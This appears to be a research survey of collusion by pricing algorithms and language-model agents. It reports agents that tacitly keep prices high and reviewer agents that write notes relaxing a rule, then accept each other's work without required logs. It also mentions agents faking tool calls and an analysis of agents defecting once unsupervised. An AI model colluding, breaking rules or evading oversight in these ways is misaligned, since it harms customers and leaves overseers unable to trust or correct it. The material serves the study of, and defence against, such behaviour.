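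Economists measure how well such a market works by its efficiency, the total gain from its trades divided by the largest total gain possible. Suppose two buyers value an item at $100 and $70, and two sellers have costs of $40 and $90. The largest possible gain is $60, which occurs when the $100 buyer trades with the $40 seller and the other two don't trade. If instead the $70 buyer trades with the $40 seller, and the $100 buyer with the $90 seller, the gains are $30 and $10, so efficiency is 40/60, or about 67%.

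Buyers and sellers now meet in random pairs. Each buyer bids a random amount up to its value, each seller asks a random amount between its cost and $100, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The $100 buyer and the $40 seller trade in 30% of their meetings, compared with about 11% and 5% for the two less efficient pairs. The best trade therefore happens first about 66% of the time, and average efficiency is about 89%. Without the ban on losses, all four would eventually trade and efficiency would always be 67%.

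In Gode and Sunder's markets, random traders that were barred from trading at a loss achieved close to 100% efficiency, much like human traders. A market can therefore be efficient even when its agents have almost no abilities, provided its rules block the worst trades. But efficiency does not measure how the gains are divided. A seller that prices at random will lose money to one that doesn't, so firms have a strong reason to use more capable programs. Random traders cannot collude in the sense used here because their bids do not respond to other traders' actions.

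### How pricing programs learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues studied programs that learn to respond. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In their market, a situation s is the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the last round, and an action a is the price that a program charges next. After earning a profit π and reaching a new situation s′, the program updates its estimate:

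Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over every price a′ that the program could charge in the new situation. The learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts, and δ is the discount factor. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analysed most closely, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15.

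A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. Calvano and colleagues therefore made each program choose a price at random with a probability that fell from 100% at the start to about 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

The programs had no information about demand or each other, and they could not communicate. They chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the price a monopolist selling both products would charge. With two sellers and a memory of one round, each program could face 15² = 225 situations and had to learn 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. A session ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters.

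They measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist. The average was 0.85, or 85%.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round, then letting both continue with what they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The two then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by about 3 to 4%, and over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. Profits tended to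 be higher in settings where punishments were harsher.

The programs learned to end the punishment after a time, unlike the permanent punishment of game theory. Permanent punishment would have trapped them at low prices, because both programs were experimenting and one would eventually have cut its price at random. When the researchers forced only a small cut, both programs charged even less in the next round. This supports the view that the programs had learned to punish, because a system that simply drifted back to its usual prices would not have lowered them further.

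The punishment lasted several rounds, although each program remembered only one round. A moderately low pair of prices led to a slightly higher pair in the next round, and so on, so the latest prices indicated how far the punishment had progressed. One round of memory could distinguish 225 situations and therefore hold up to log₂ 225 ≈ 7.8 bits, far more than the single bit that permanent punishment requires.

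### Less memory, less patience, more sellers

Calvano and colleagues changed one condition at a time.

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| No memory of past prices | Only slightly more than the limited choice of prices can cause by itself |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost reduced from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
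| Small random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |

Removing all memory brought prices close to the competitive level, as theory predicts. The small remaining profit gain is partly an artefact, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options. If both programs chose the nearest option above it, that alone would produce a gain of about 12%.

Reducing patience also lowered profits. In this market, the threat of permanent punishment can support the monopoly price only if the discount factor, δ, is above about 0.4, but profits began to fall while δ was still well above that level. They rose slightly once δ dropped below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues suggest that changing δ also changes how quickly the program replaces old information. The weight of new information is roughly α(1 − δ), which rises 20-fold, from 0.0075 when δ is 0.95 to 0.15 when δ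 is 0. An impatient program may therefore forget what it has learned too quickly to settle on the competitive price.

Extra sellers reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it, and part of the reduction came from poorer learning. With four sellers, each program needs about 759,000 (15⁵) estimates, compared with 3,375 with two sellers. Giving three sellers more time to experiment raised the profit gain from 64% to nearly 75%.

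Limiting exploration had a smaller effect. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It was generally highest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate, though too much exploration or too low a learning rate reduced it. With little exploration, the programs were less likely to play best replies to each other, but their prices remained high.

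Another possible restriction is to make rivals harder to observe. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* that Q-learning programs could still collude if they had enough time to learn. A low price set off a price war, whether it came from a rival's cut or from a fall in demand, so customers benefited from competition only temporarily.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

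Programs can arrive at high prices without punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs produced less than competitive firms would, which raises prices. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than the others. These programs could not have been punishing each other, so they probably restricted output because they had not learned what was profitable.

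Withholding information from pricing programs can raise the prices they set. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. Even when the programs gave no weight to future profits, the first kind could end up close to the monopoly price, while the second kind priced competitively. Fish and colleagues note that, in the same study, telling Q-learning programs that demand falls as price rises can also substantially change the outcome.

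Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov similarly argue in *Collusion by Mistake* (2024) that apparently collusive prices can result from too little exploration, and that Q-learning programs price more competitively when they explore more thoroughly. If they are right, a designer who tries to prevent collusion by making such programs less capable may raise the prices that customers pay.

Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that their result is not purely a failure of this kind. Their programs priced nearly competitively when they had no memory, and with memory they punished price cuts. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, each program played a best reply to the other along the path prices actually took. On average, the programs gave up only about 0.2% of what they could have earned. But they rarely learned a best reply for every situation that might arise, as expected of programs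 that learn by trial and error.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raise a separate objection, that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. With parameters in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would be about 97 years at one price change an hour, or 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues accept that the speed of learning is an open issue, but point out that prices start to rise much earlier.

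Q-learning programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each program's strategy fits the partner it trained with, according to research summarised in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026). A firm that saves time by training its program against a simulated rival could therefore find that the program doesn't collude with real ones. The experiment by Calvano and colleagues helps explain this, because different pairs settled on different prices, mostly between 1.62 and 1.97, and punished departures from them in different ways. A program that settled on 1.89 might treat a new rival's usual price of 1.74 as a cut and respond with a price war. The Diplomacy agents that trained separately also failed to coordinate, though in their case coordination was the desired outcome.

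Separating sellers from familiar rivals might therefore prevent this kind of collusion without weakening any program. The effect may be temporary if the programs keep learning, since the new pair could also learn to collude.

### Language models and the wording of instructions

A language model can set prices without a special training period. Fish and colleagues tested whether such models would also charge high prices, using almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that its rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through prices.

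The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two endings to the instructions. The first repeated the aim of maximising profit and told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive strategies and said that charging less than a competitor typically increases sales.

Both versions produced prices above the competitive level of about 1.47. With the second ending, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 55% on Calvano and colleagues' measure. The first ending produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits close to a monopolist's. These results took 300 rounds instead of several hundred thousand.

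When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, agents with either set of instructions answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials, so missing knowledge did not explain the difference. The second ending lowered prices just by making this fact more prominent. A designer who left out any mention of undercutting, perhaps to avoid encouraging aggressive behaviour, would have raised prices.

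Wording mattered even more in a simulated auction, where two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally. In theory, competition should push both bids close to the item's full value. Agents reminded that lower bids lead to lower payments often bid far less and earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those reminded that higher bids are more likely to win bid almost the full value and earned only 0.6%. There were 12 sessions with each reminder.

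When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers instructions with different endings, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the more aggressive ending charged less than its rival and earned more. The other seller charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

### Fear of a price war

The agents' notes suggest why prices stayed high. In some, the agents wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, more often with the first ending. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affect its behaviour. They went back to earlier points in the sessions, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The average price rose by 0.039. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it fell by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the 0.45 gap between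 the competitive and monopoly prices. The replacement also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, so the inserted sentence may not account for all of the effect.

The agents also responded weakly to each other's prices. With the first ending, when one agent cut its price by $1, the other cut its own by about 10 cents on average in the next round. With the second ending, the response was only about 2 cents, with weak evidence that it differed from zero. Even if the first agent kept its price $1 lower permanently, the estimates for the first ending imply that the other would eventually cut its price by only about 20 cents (0.103/(1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.20). The agents may therefore have overestimated how harshly their rivals would punish a price cut. However, the estimates come from ordinary price movements, and the response to a sudden large cut could have been stronger.

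Fish and colleagues added an instruction telling agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. If fear of a price war keeps prices high, this should lower them, but it had essentially no effect. The average price over 12 sessions was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the same instructions without this addition. The agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model reason about it more.

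Reducing the discount factor had worked in the Q-learning programs because δ directly determined their objective. A sentence in an instruction is only one influence on a language model, and the instruction here still set maximum profit over many periods as the goal. The result shows that designers cannot assume an instruction has reduced a language model's patience, though patience may still affect how the model behaves.

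Fish and colleagues also tested how the agents' notes affected pricing in a market with one seller. The agent found the monopoly price in all 12 sessions when it kept its notes, but in only six when the researchers erased them between rounds, even though it still saw the last 100 rounds of market data. Restricting memory can therefore make an agent worse at pricing, but this test doesn't show whether it would make two competing agents collude less.

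The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the main test with GPT-5.2 and the first ending. The average price was 1.79, and average profits imply a profit gain of about 43%, which is below GPT-4's near-monopoly profits but still well above the competitive level. Cahyono ran a pilot of the same market with a later model, GPT-6-Luna, to see if it could be used to study whether collusion persists once its cause is gone. The pilot was not a usable test because new agents did not price competitively by default. Erasing an agent's history may therefore do little in such a market, although it ended collusion in Cahyono's main experiment, in which agents checked each other's work.

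It is also unclear whether developers could remove the behaviour by filtering training data. Fish and colleagues do not know what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars, but think it plausible that public documents about competition law, including research papers like their own, contribute. Removing those documents would also remove material a model could use to learn what the law forbids.

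### Unequal models and divided markets

Designers might try to make collusion harder by giving competing agents different abilities. According to Cahyono's summary of work by Keppo and colleagues, language models of different sizes still colluded with each other, but a language model and a Q-learning program did not. Limiting one seller to a smaller model may therefore do little to protect customers, while using a different type of program may disrupt collusion. This is consistent with the double auctions of Agrawal and colleagues, where mixing models from two companies had a limited effect.

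Keppo and colleagues also found that adding sellers reduced collusion overall, but one more seller did not always help. Adding competitors is therefore a less predictable remedy than one might expect from the Q-learning results.

Language models can also reduce competition by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses as its test case an earlier experiment with several products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Firms run by language models with persistent memory came to specialise in different products without communicating directly. Once each firm has most of one product's market, it has less reason to cut prices, and an inspector looking for a price war or matching prices may find neither.

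Buyers increasingly use agents too, and limits on sellers do not correct those agents' weaknesses. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study of "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit biases in language-model shopping agents. Making the shopping agents less capable could worsen this exploitation if it left them with more biases.

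### Stated and enforced rules

A merchant who asks a language model whether it will collude may get a misleading answer. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a user to collude with other sellers, yet in the researchers' pricing experiment, GPT-4 agents with ordinary instructions charged prices well above the competitive level. The model may have interpreted the question as being about explicit agreements, which the agents did not make.

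Cahyono cites an experiment in Cournot markets in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the agents' prompts, whereas an enforced rule worked.

Game theory suggests why. Suppose that the two sellers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma face an authority that detects high prices in any round with probability p and fines each seller F, but does not fine a seller that undercuts. Keeping prices high is then worth 3 − pF per round instead of 3, and the threat of permanent punishment supports high prices only if

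δ ≥ (2 + pF)/4.

A fine of 10 with a 10% chance of detection raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and a 20% chance raises it to 1, so no amount of patience is enough. A rule that exists only in the instructions doesn't change these payoffs. An agent might still obey it, but gains nothing by doing so if its other instructions reward profit.

Other remedies change incentives or the mix of participants. Cahyono cites a study in which agents paid deposits and lost them if an overseer caught them being dishonest, which reduced collusion. Another study found that a single participant can break algorithmic collusion by following a no-regret strategy. Over time, such a strategy does at least about as well on average as the best single action would have done in hindsight. A seller following one will not keep its price high for long if a lower price would have earned more against the prices its rivals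 charged. This approach adds an ability instead of removing one, but some seller has to choose to use it.

Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes. High prices may also come from programs that have learned badly, and a fine based on prices alone would treat both cases alike. An authority with access to the programs could run the test that Calvano and colleagues used, which forces one program to cut its price and records how the others respond. But firms rarely disclose their pricing software and may not understand it themselves. In a speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said that a company that does not understand its pricing software cannot claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme.

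## Deleting the memory of language-model agents

Operators can usually shorten or delete a language-model agent's record of past events without retraining the model. Experiments on groups of these agents show that they can still coordinate with a short record, and that deleting part of a record often does not stop collusion.

### Conventions among agents with short memories

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested agents with short memories in the naming game, a standard experiment on how groups come to share a word. The software repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees only the choices and points from its own last five encounters. Its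 instructions describe a game with one other player and do not mention a wider group.

If the agents chose at random, they would match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per encounter (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). Instead, groups running on each of four models settled on a single letter. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on one, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

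Five encounters is more memory than a tit-for-tat player needs, so it is not surprising that agents could coordinate with it. But the convention also outlasted any agent's memory of how it began, because after more than five encounters an agent had no record of its early failures. The convention survived because every new partner used the same letter, which put that letter back into the agent's memory.

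Groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M 26 times and Q 14 times, a difference small enough to be chance.

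Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the Llama 3.1 preference to the agents' third encounter. Until then, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched to their partner's letter after a failure, whichever letter it was. But after two failures, agents that had last played Q switched to M 85% of the time, while those that had last played M switched to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences of this kind grew as agents met others that already favoured M. A safety test of a single agent with an empty memory would have missed the preference.

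The researchers then planted agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one planted agent was enough to overturn agreement on Q, but agreement on M held until there were six. Llama 2 groups needed 16 planted agents out of 24 to abandon M. Llama 3.1 groups that began with agreement on Q switched to M without any planted agents.

Deleting the agents' memory altogether would not always have prevented agreement. When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A. Copies of the same model can therefore agree even without memory, because they share a default choice.

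### Whether the models already knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions were emergent. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents may therefore have reproduced research findings from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg add that the experiment's code limits an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes further matches more likely.

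Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models how many players the game had, and every answer was two (*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*). A player who believed this would stick to the first letter that worked. Because different pairs start with different letters, a group of such players would never agree on one letter. Knowledge of the game also does not explain why a few planted agents could overturn a convention, or why the preferred letter depended on the model.

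The reply is convincing about these group effects but less so about the habit of repeating whatever worked, which the models may well have learned from text. The habit's origin matters little for memory restriction, because cutting a model's record to five encounters doesn't remove anything it learned in training.

### A rule that two agents cannot satisfy

Cahyono studied a form of agreement that breaks a rule, unlike agreement on a letter, which is harmless. The task comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, work through a series of episodes. In every episode, each agent checks a different piece of Python code against its specification and records whether it has a bug. They exchange short messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

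The rule allows an agent to accept only after receiving the complete log of what the other agent did. In Cahyono's version, each agent can send two messages of 200 characters, but the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. No agent can send a complete log, so under the rule both agents must reject.

The reward works against the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same task, shows that if the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model tested got about 87% of its tasks right, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. Making the agents worse at their own tasks would weaken the incentive to accept, but the incentive would disappear only when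 half of their work was wrong (p = 0.5).

After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory. An agent that follows the rule is usually told that its verdict was wrong. In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. Some pairs instead agreed openly to accept each other's summaries. Across ten models, both agents accepted work without logs at least once in 94% of runs. This counts as collusion here because it benefits both agents and breaks a rule.

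### What happens when one thing changes

Cahyono tested what keeps such collusion going once it has formed. Pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played until both had accepted in the same episode twice. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point, 15 per model and 45 in all, then resumed it many times, changing one thing each time and usually running five more episodes. The experiment comprised 1,325 runs. Because every change was tested on the same histories, differences between the results do not depend on how each pair began to collude.

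The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
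| One agent replaced, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories deleted, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories deleted, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that had never received one did not collude in any of 450 episodes, but ending the reward had little effect. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded less when notified that the reward had ended, but the drop appeared in only 8 of 15 histories and could be due to chance.

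The penalty should have worked on agents that simply followed their payoffs. With a partner who is right 87% of the time, it would reduce the value of accepting from 8.7 points to −1.3, below the 1.3 for rejecting. But the agents saw a lower score with no explanation and had four episodes to work out why. Naming the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a modest one on the other models, so a fine changes these agents' behaviour more reliably if they know what it is for.

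Agents were replaced by deleting their memory and keeping their name. After the reward ended, the new agent never accepted without a log, so the pair stopped colluding. The agent that kept its memory still accepted without a log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Q-learning programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, but these agents had learned to accept a summary from any sender. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new made no difference.

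While the reward remained in place, newcomers also learned to accept. Within five episodes, the two agents had accepted together at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model.

The agents might have been repeating whatever filled their records. To test this, Cahyono cut the histories short before the pairs had colluded, when most verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to permit summaries. The agents' first verdict was to accept in 88 of 90 cases, so repetition alone is a poor explanation. The control is imperfect because a new rule gives an agent a clear reason to change, whereas the end of a reward only removes a reason to continue.

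### Deleting part of the record

Full deletion ended collusion in every history when the reward ended at the same time. This was expected because the models did not change during the runs, so a pair with no memory and no reward was the same as a new pair that had never been rewarded. The partial deletion results are more informative. In these runs, Cahyono removed one part of both agents' records after the reward had ended without notice.

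| Part removed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part of memory, and stopped completely only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. An operator who inspected and deleted the agents' private notes would have achieved very little, although the notes seem a natural choice because agents first relax the rule there.

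One part of the record can also substitute for another. GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 66% of episodes without their notes and 26% without the reasons for their verdicts, but in only 3% without both. With Gemini, the effect of deleting messages depended on how the collusion had begun. Collusion fell to 22% of episodes in pairs that had drifted into it, but was still 96% in pairs that had openly agreed to it, of which there were only five. Cahyono suggests that these five pairs had restated their agreement elsewhere, for instance in the reasons for their verdicts.

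Keeping only the latest episodes was more effective, though Cahyono tested this on just five GPT-6-Luna histories. Agents that could remember two episodes stopped colluding immediately after the reward ended. Those that could remember five colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that, when they no longer remembered any rewarded episodes. Agents with full memories colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods.

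In the naming game, agents with a memory of five encounters kept a convention indefinitely. The results probably differ because matching letters continued to earn points, while accepting a summary no longer did. A short memory may therefore let a habit fade only after it stops being rewarded. It can also make agents learn a habit more slowly, because they accumulate less feedback. Luo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues reduced collusion by restricting the history that agents could see.

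### Repairing the cause

Cahyono also repaired the channel and told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. To check whether Alice would read the logs, Cahyono made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with deleted memories never accepted it. The colluding agents did almost as well as new ones even though they kept their entire history.

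The repair was easy because the cause was part of the experiment's design. In a real company, people may not know which rule the agents have found impossible to follow. But this result suggests looking for such a rule before deleting any memory.

It is also unclear how bad the collusion was. Agents that followed the rule would have rejected every piece of correct work, and Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, the collusion rarely extended to other misconduct. An auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, and warned that a "no" would cost their partner 10 points. The agents did not lie to protect the partner in any of 60 answers, and they accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong in only 2 of 27 cases.

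### How far deletion can be relied on

The effect of deletion did not last while the reward continued. After losing both memories, all 15 DeepSeek pairs, 4 of 15 Gemini pairs and 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs were colluding again within five episodes. The DeepSeek pairs in the saved histories had taken about three episodes on average to begin colluding. To interrupt collusion by regular deletion, an operator would have to delete the DeepSeek agents' memories so often that they would have almost no memory.

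The main results come from one kind of task, checking code. When Cahyono repeated most of the experiment with five GPT-6-Luna histories in which the agents searched a database, collusion again continued after the reward ended unannounced and stopped when the agents lost their memories. But just telling the agents that the reward had ended nearly stopped it too, with one collusive episode in 25. The agents' records were complete transcripts, whereas many systems store summaries or retrieve selected passages, and collusion might survive better or worse in those. Cahyono also used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped more easily.

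An agent may also find a substitute for a deleted memory. In a trial run of the double auction from Agrawal and colleagues, sellers with deleted memories read the public record of past trades and asked the same price as before. The run did not test collusion, because four of the five sessions were trading near or below the competitive price and no seller could gain by undercutting. But it shows how a public record can substitute for a seller's own memory. In a different setting, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave one agent a harmful goal. With the memory tool disabled, a later agent carried out the goal in 11% of runs, down from 71%. The goal still spread in those runs because agents saved it in ordinary files instead.

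### The work that memory supports

Luo and colleagues object that restricting history removes the memory that makes long-running agents useful, but they do not measure how much usefulness is lost. Cahyono's task would show little of this loss, because each piece of code comes with its own specification and an agent can check it without recalling earlier pieces.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how much worse agents perform without memory. In the pricing study by Fish and colleagues, a single seller often missed the most profitable price once it lost its notes. In the naming game with ten letters, agents without any memory or shared default would lose 35 points per encounter, while a group with a convention gains 100. Agents use the same memory to settle on a letter nobody chose and to do their job. If its memory were deleted, an agent working on a program for several days would lose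 its record of what its user had asked for and which repairs had already failed.

Partial deletion would avoid some of these losses, but operators cannot easily tell which part to remove. Messages mattered most for GPT-6-Luna and hardly at all for DeepSeek. The messages may also contain information the agents need for their work.

### Retraining the agents instead

Deleting the agents' memory doesn't change the model, so the next pair of agents can learn the same behaviour from the same feedback. Luo and colleagues instead retrained the model, Qwen3.6-27B, to follow the rule with its memory intact. Their version of the task allows five rounds of messages, still too few for a complete log, and the reward continues throughout.

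An obvious approach would be to reward correct verdicts in training and add a penalty, λ, for accepting faulty work. Suppose that accepting without a log earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, while rejecting earns −1 and 1. Accepting is then worth more on average whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

Rejection would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded about 11 at p = 0.87, or 36 at p = 0.95. The more reliable the agents are, the larger the penalty must be, and nobody knows the right size in advance.

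Luo and colleagues avoided this by making the training reward depend on whether the complete log has arrived. If it has, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If it has not, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work was correct. Rejecting is then better than accepting without the log for every value of p, but an agent that receives the log still gains by reading it and judging correctly. Training used the new reward to adjust the model, while the agents saw only the original points and feedback.

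The same model also has to do its own tasks, and training it only as a reviewer made it worse at them. After four rounds of training, it solved 80.8% of its tasks, down from 85.8%. Adding a separate reward for correct work prevented this drop, and the model solved 86.7%.

After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, the researchers tested the model on ten new series of ten episodes. Both agents accepted without logs in 1% of episodes, down from 65% before training, and they solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before. In a version of the task where the log could be sent, the model accepted 92.3% of the time when the complete log arrived, almost exactly as often as before training, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

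After most rejections, the trained agents still read messages saying they had been wrong. They wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these messages, compared with 78% before training. When they wrote such a note, they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%. Their memories still recorded the pressure to break the rule, but that pressure influenced their verdicts much less.

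Retraining also protects an agent when its partner has not been retrained. In such a pair, the retrained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. A company could therefore protect its own reviewing agent without controlling anyone else's. Deletion does not give lasting protection, because an agent with an empty memory can learn from the reward to accept without the log.

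The evidence for retraining is narrower in other ways. Luo and colleagues tested only one model, and only on the task it was trained on, although rewording the rule or changing the message limit hardly affected the result. Their pairs of agents started with no history, so the tests do not show whether a trained agent would give up collusion already recorded in its memory. Even when the agents could send complete logs, they accepted each other's work without one in a third of verdicts, though in most of these cases the log was nearly complete or only formatted differently.

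The method also needs a rule that a program can check. Software can confirm that a log has arrived or that a test has passed, but not that an argument is sound. Agents must also be unable to alter the evidence. Luo and colleagues note that agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. They suggest signing tool outputs or keeping logs that agents can add to but not change.

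## Limiting how agents reason about one another

An agent with an empty memory can still work out what another agent is likely to do. This ability, known as theory of mind, helps with both teamwork and collusion, and designers can try to limit it directly.

Two proposals define exactly how to limit an agent's reasoning about other agents. One has the agent ignore how its choice will affect others, and the other has it draw no conclusions from the choices others have made. Experiments on groups of language models are less exact. Most of them change an instruction or swap one model for another, and neither change shows clearly what would happen if agents lacked the ability to reason about one another.

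### Ignoring one's influence on others

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) starts from causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the action it expects to have the best consequences, even if that action is deceiving its overseer. Shimi and Hubinger did not know how to define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they looked for a broader restriction that would also rule it out. LCDT (the L stands for "lonely") makes an agent decide as if its choice could not influence any other agent, including its own future self.

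The agent uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and labels mark the decisions of agents. Before choosing, it traces every path from its own decision to another agent's decision and cuts the last arrow. For an agent that sends its overseer a progress report, the cut looks like this:

Full diagram: report → overseer's screen → overseer's decision → agent's budget

Cut diagram: report → overseer's screen ✕ overseer's decision → agent's budget

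The agent still estimates what the overseer will decide, but this estimate doesn't depend on what the report contains, so the agent expects to gain nothing from a false report. This restriction applies only while the agent is choosing. At other times, it can learn how people respond to reports.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an LCDT agent would defect in every round. It assumes that defecting now changes neither player's later moves, so it considers only the immediate gain. The threat of permanent punishment does not deter it, however patient it is. It can still plan for the distant future when the effect of its action does not depend on another agent's response. Because LCDT counts only causal effects, the agent also would not cooperate on the grounds that similar agents choose alike, as Yudkowsky worried very capable systems might.

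Shimi and Hubinger illustrate the intended benefit with a problem about training. An agent passes through a training stage, where an overseer checks its action, and then a deployment stage without one, but it cannot tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating at both stages earns nothing. An agent that always defects gets 1. One that defects with probability 5/8 at each stage averages

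5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 5/8 × 4 ≈ 1.56,

so it pays to behave well in training some of the time. An LCDT agent assumes that its action cannot affect the overseer. Only the deployment payoff then matters to it, and it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result, because developers can see the defection during training and correct it.

### What the cut costs

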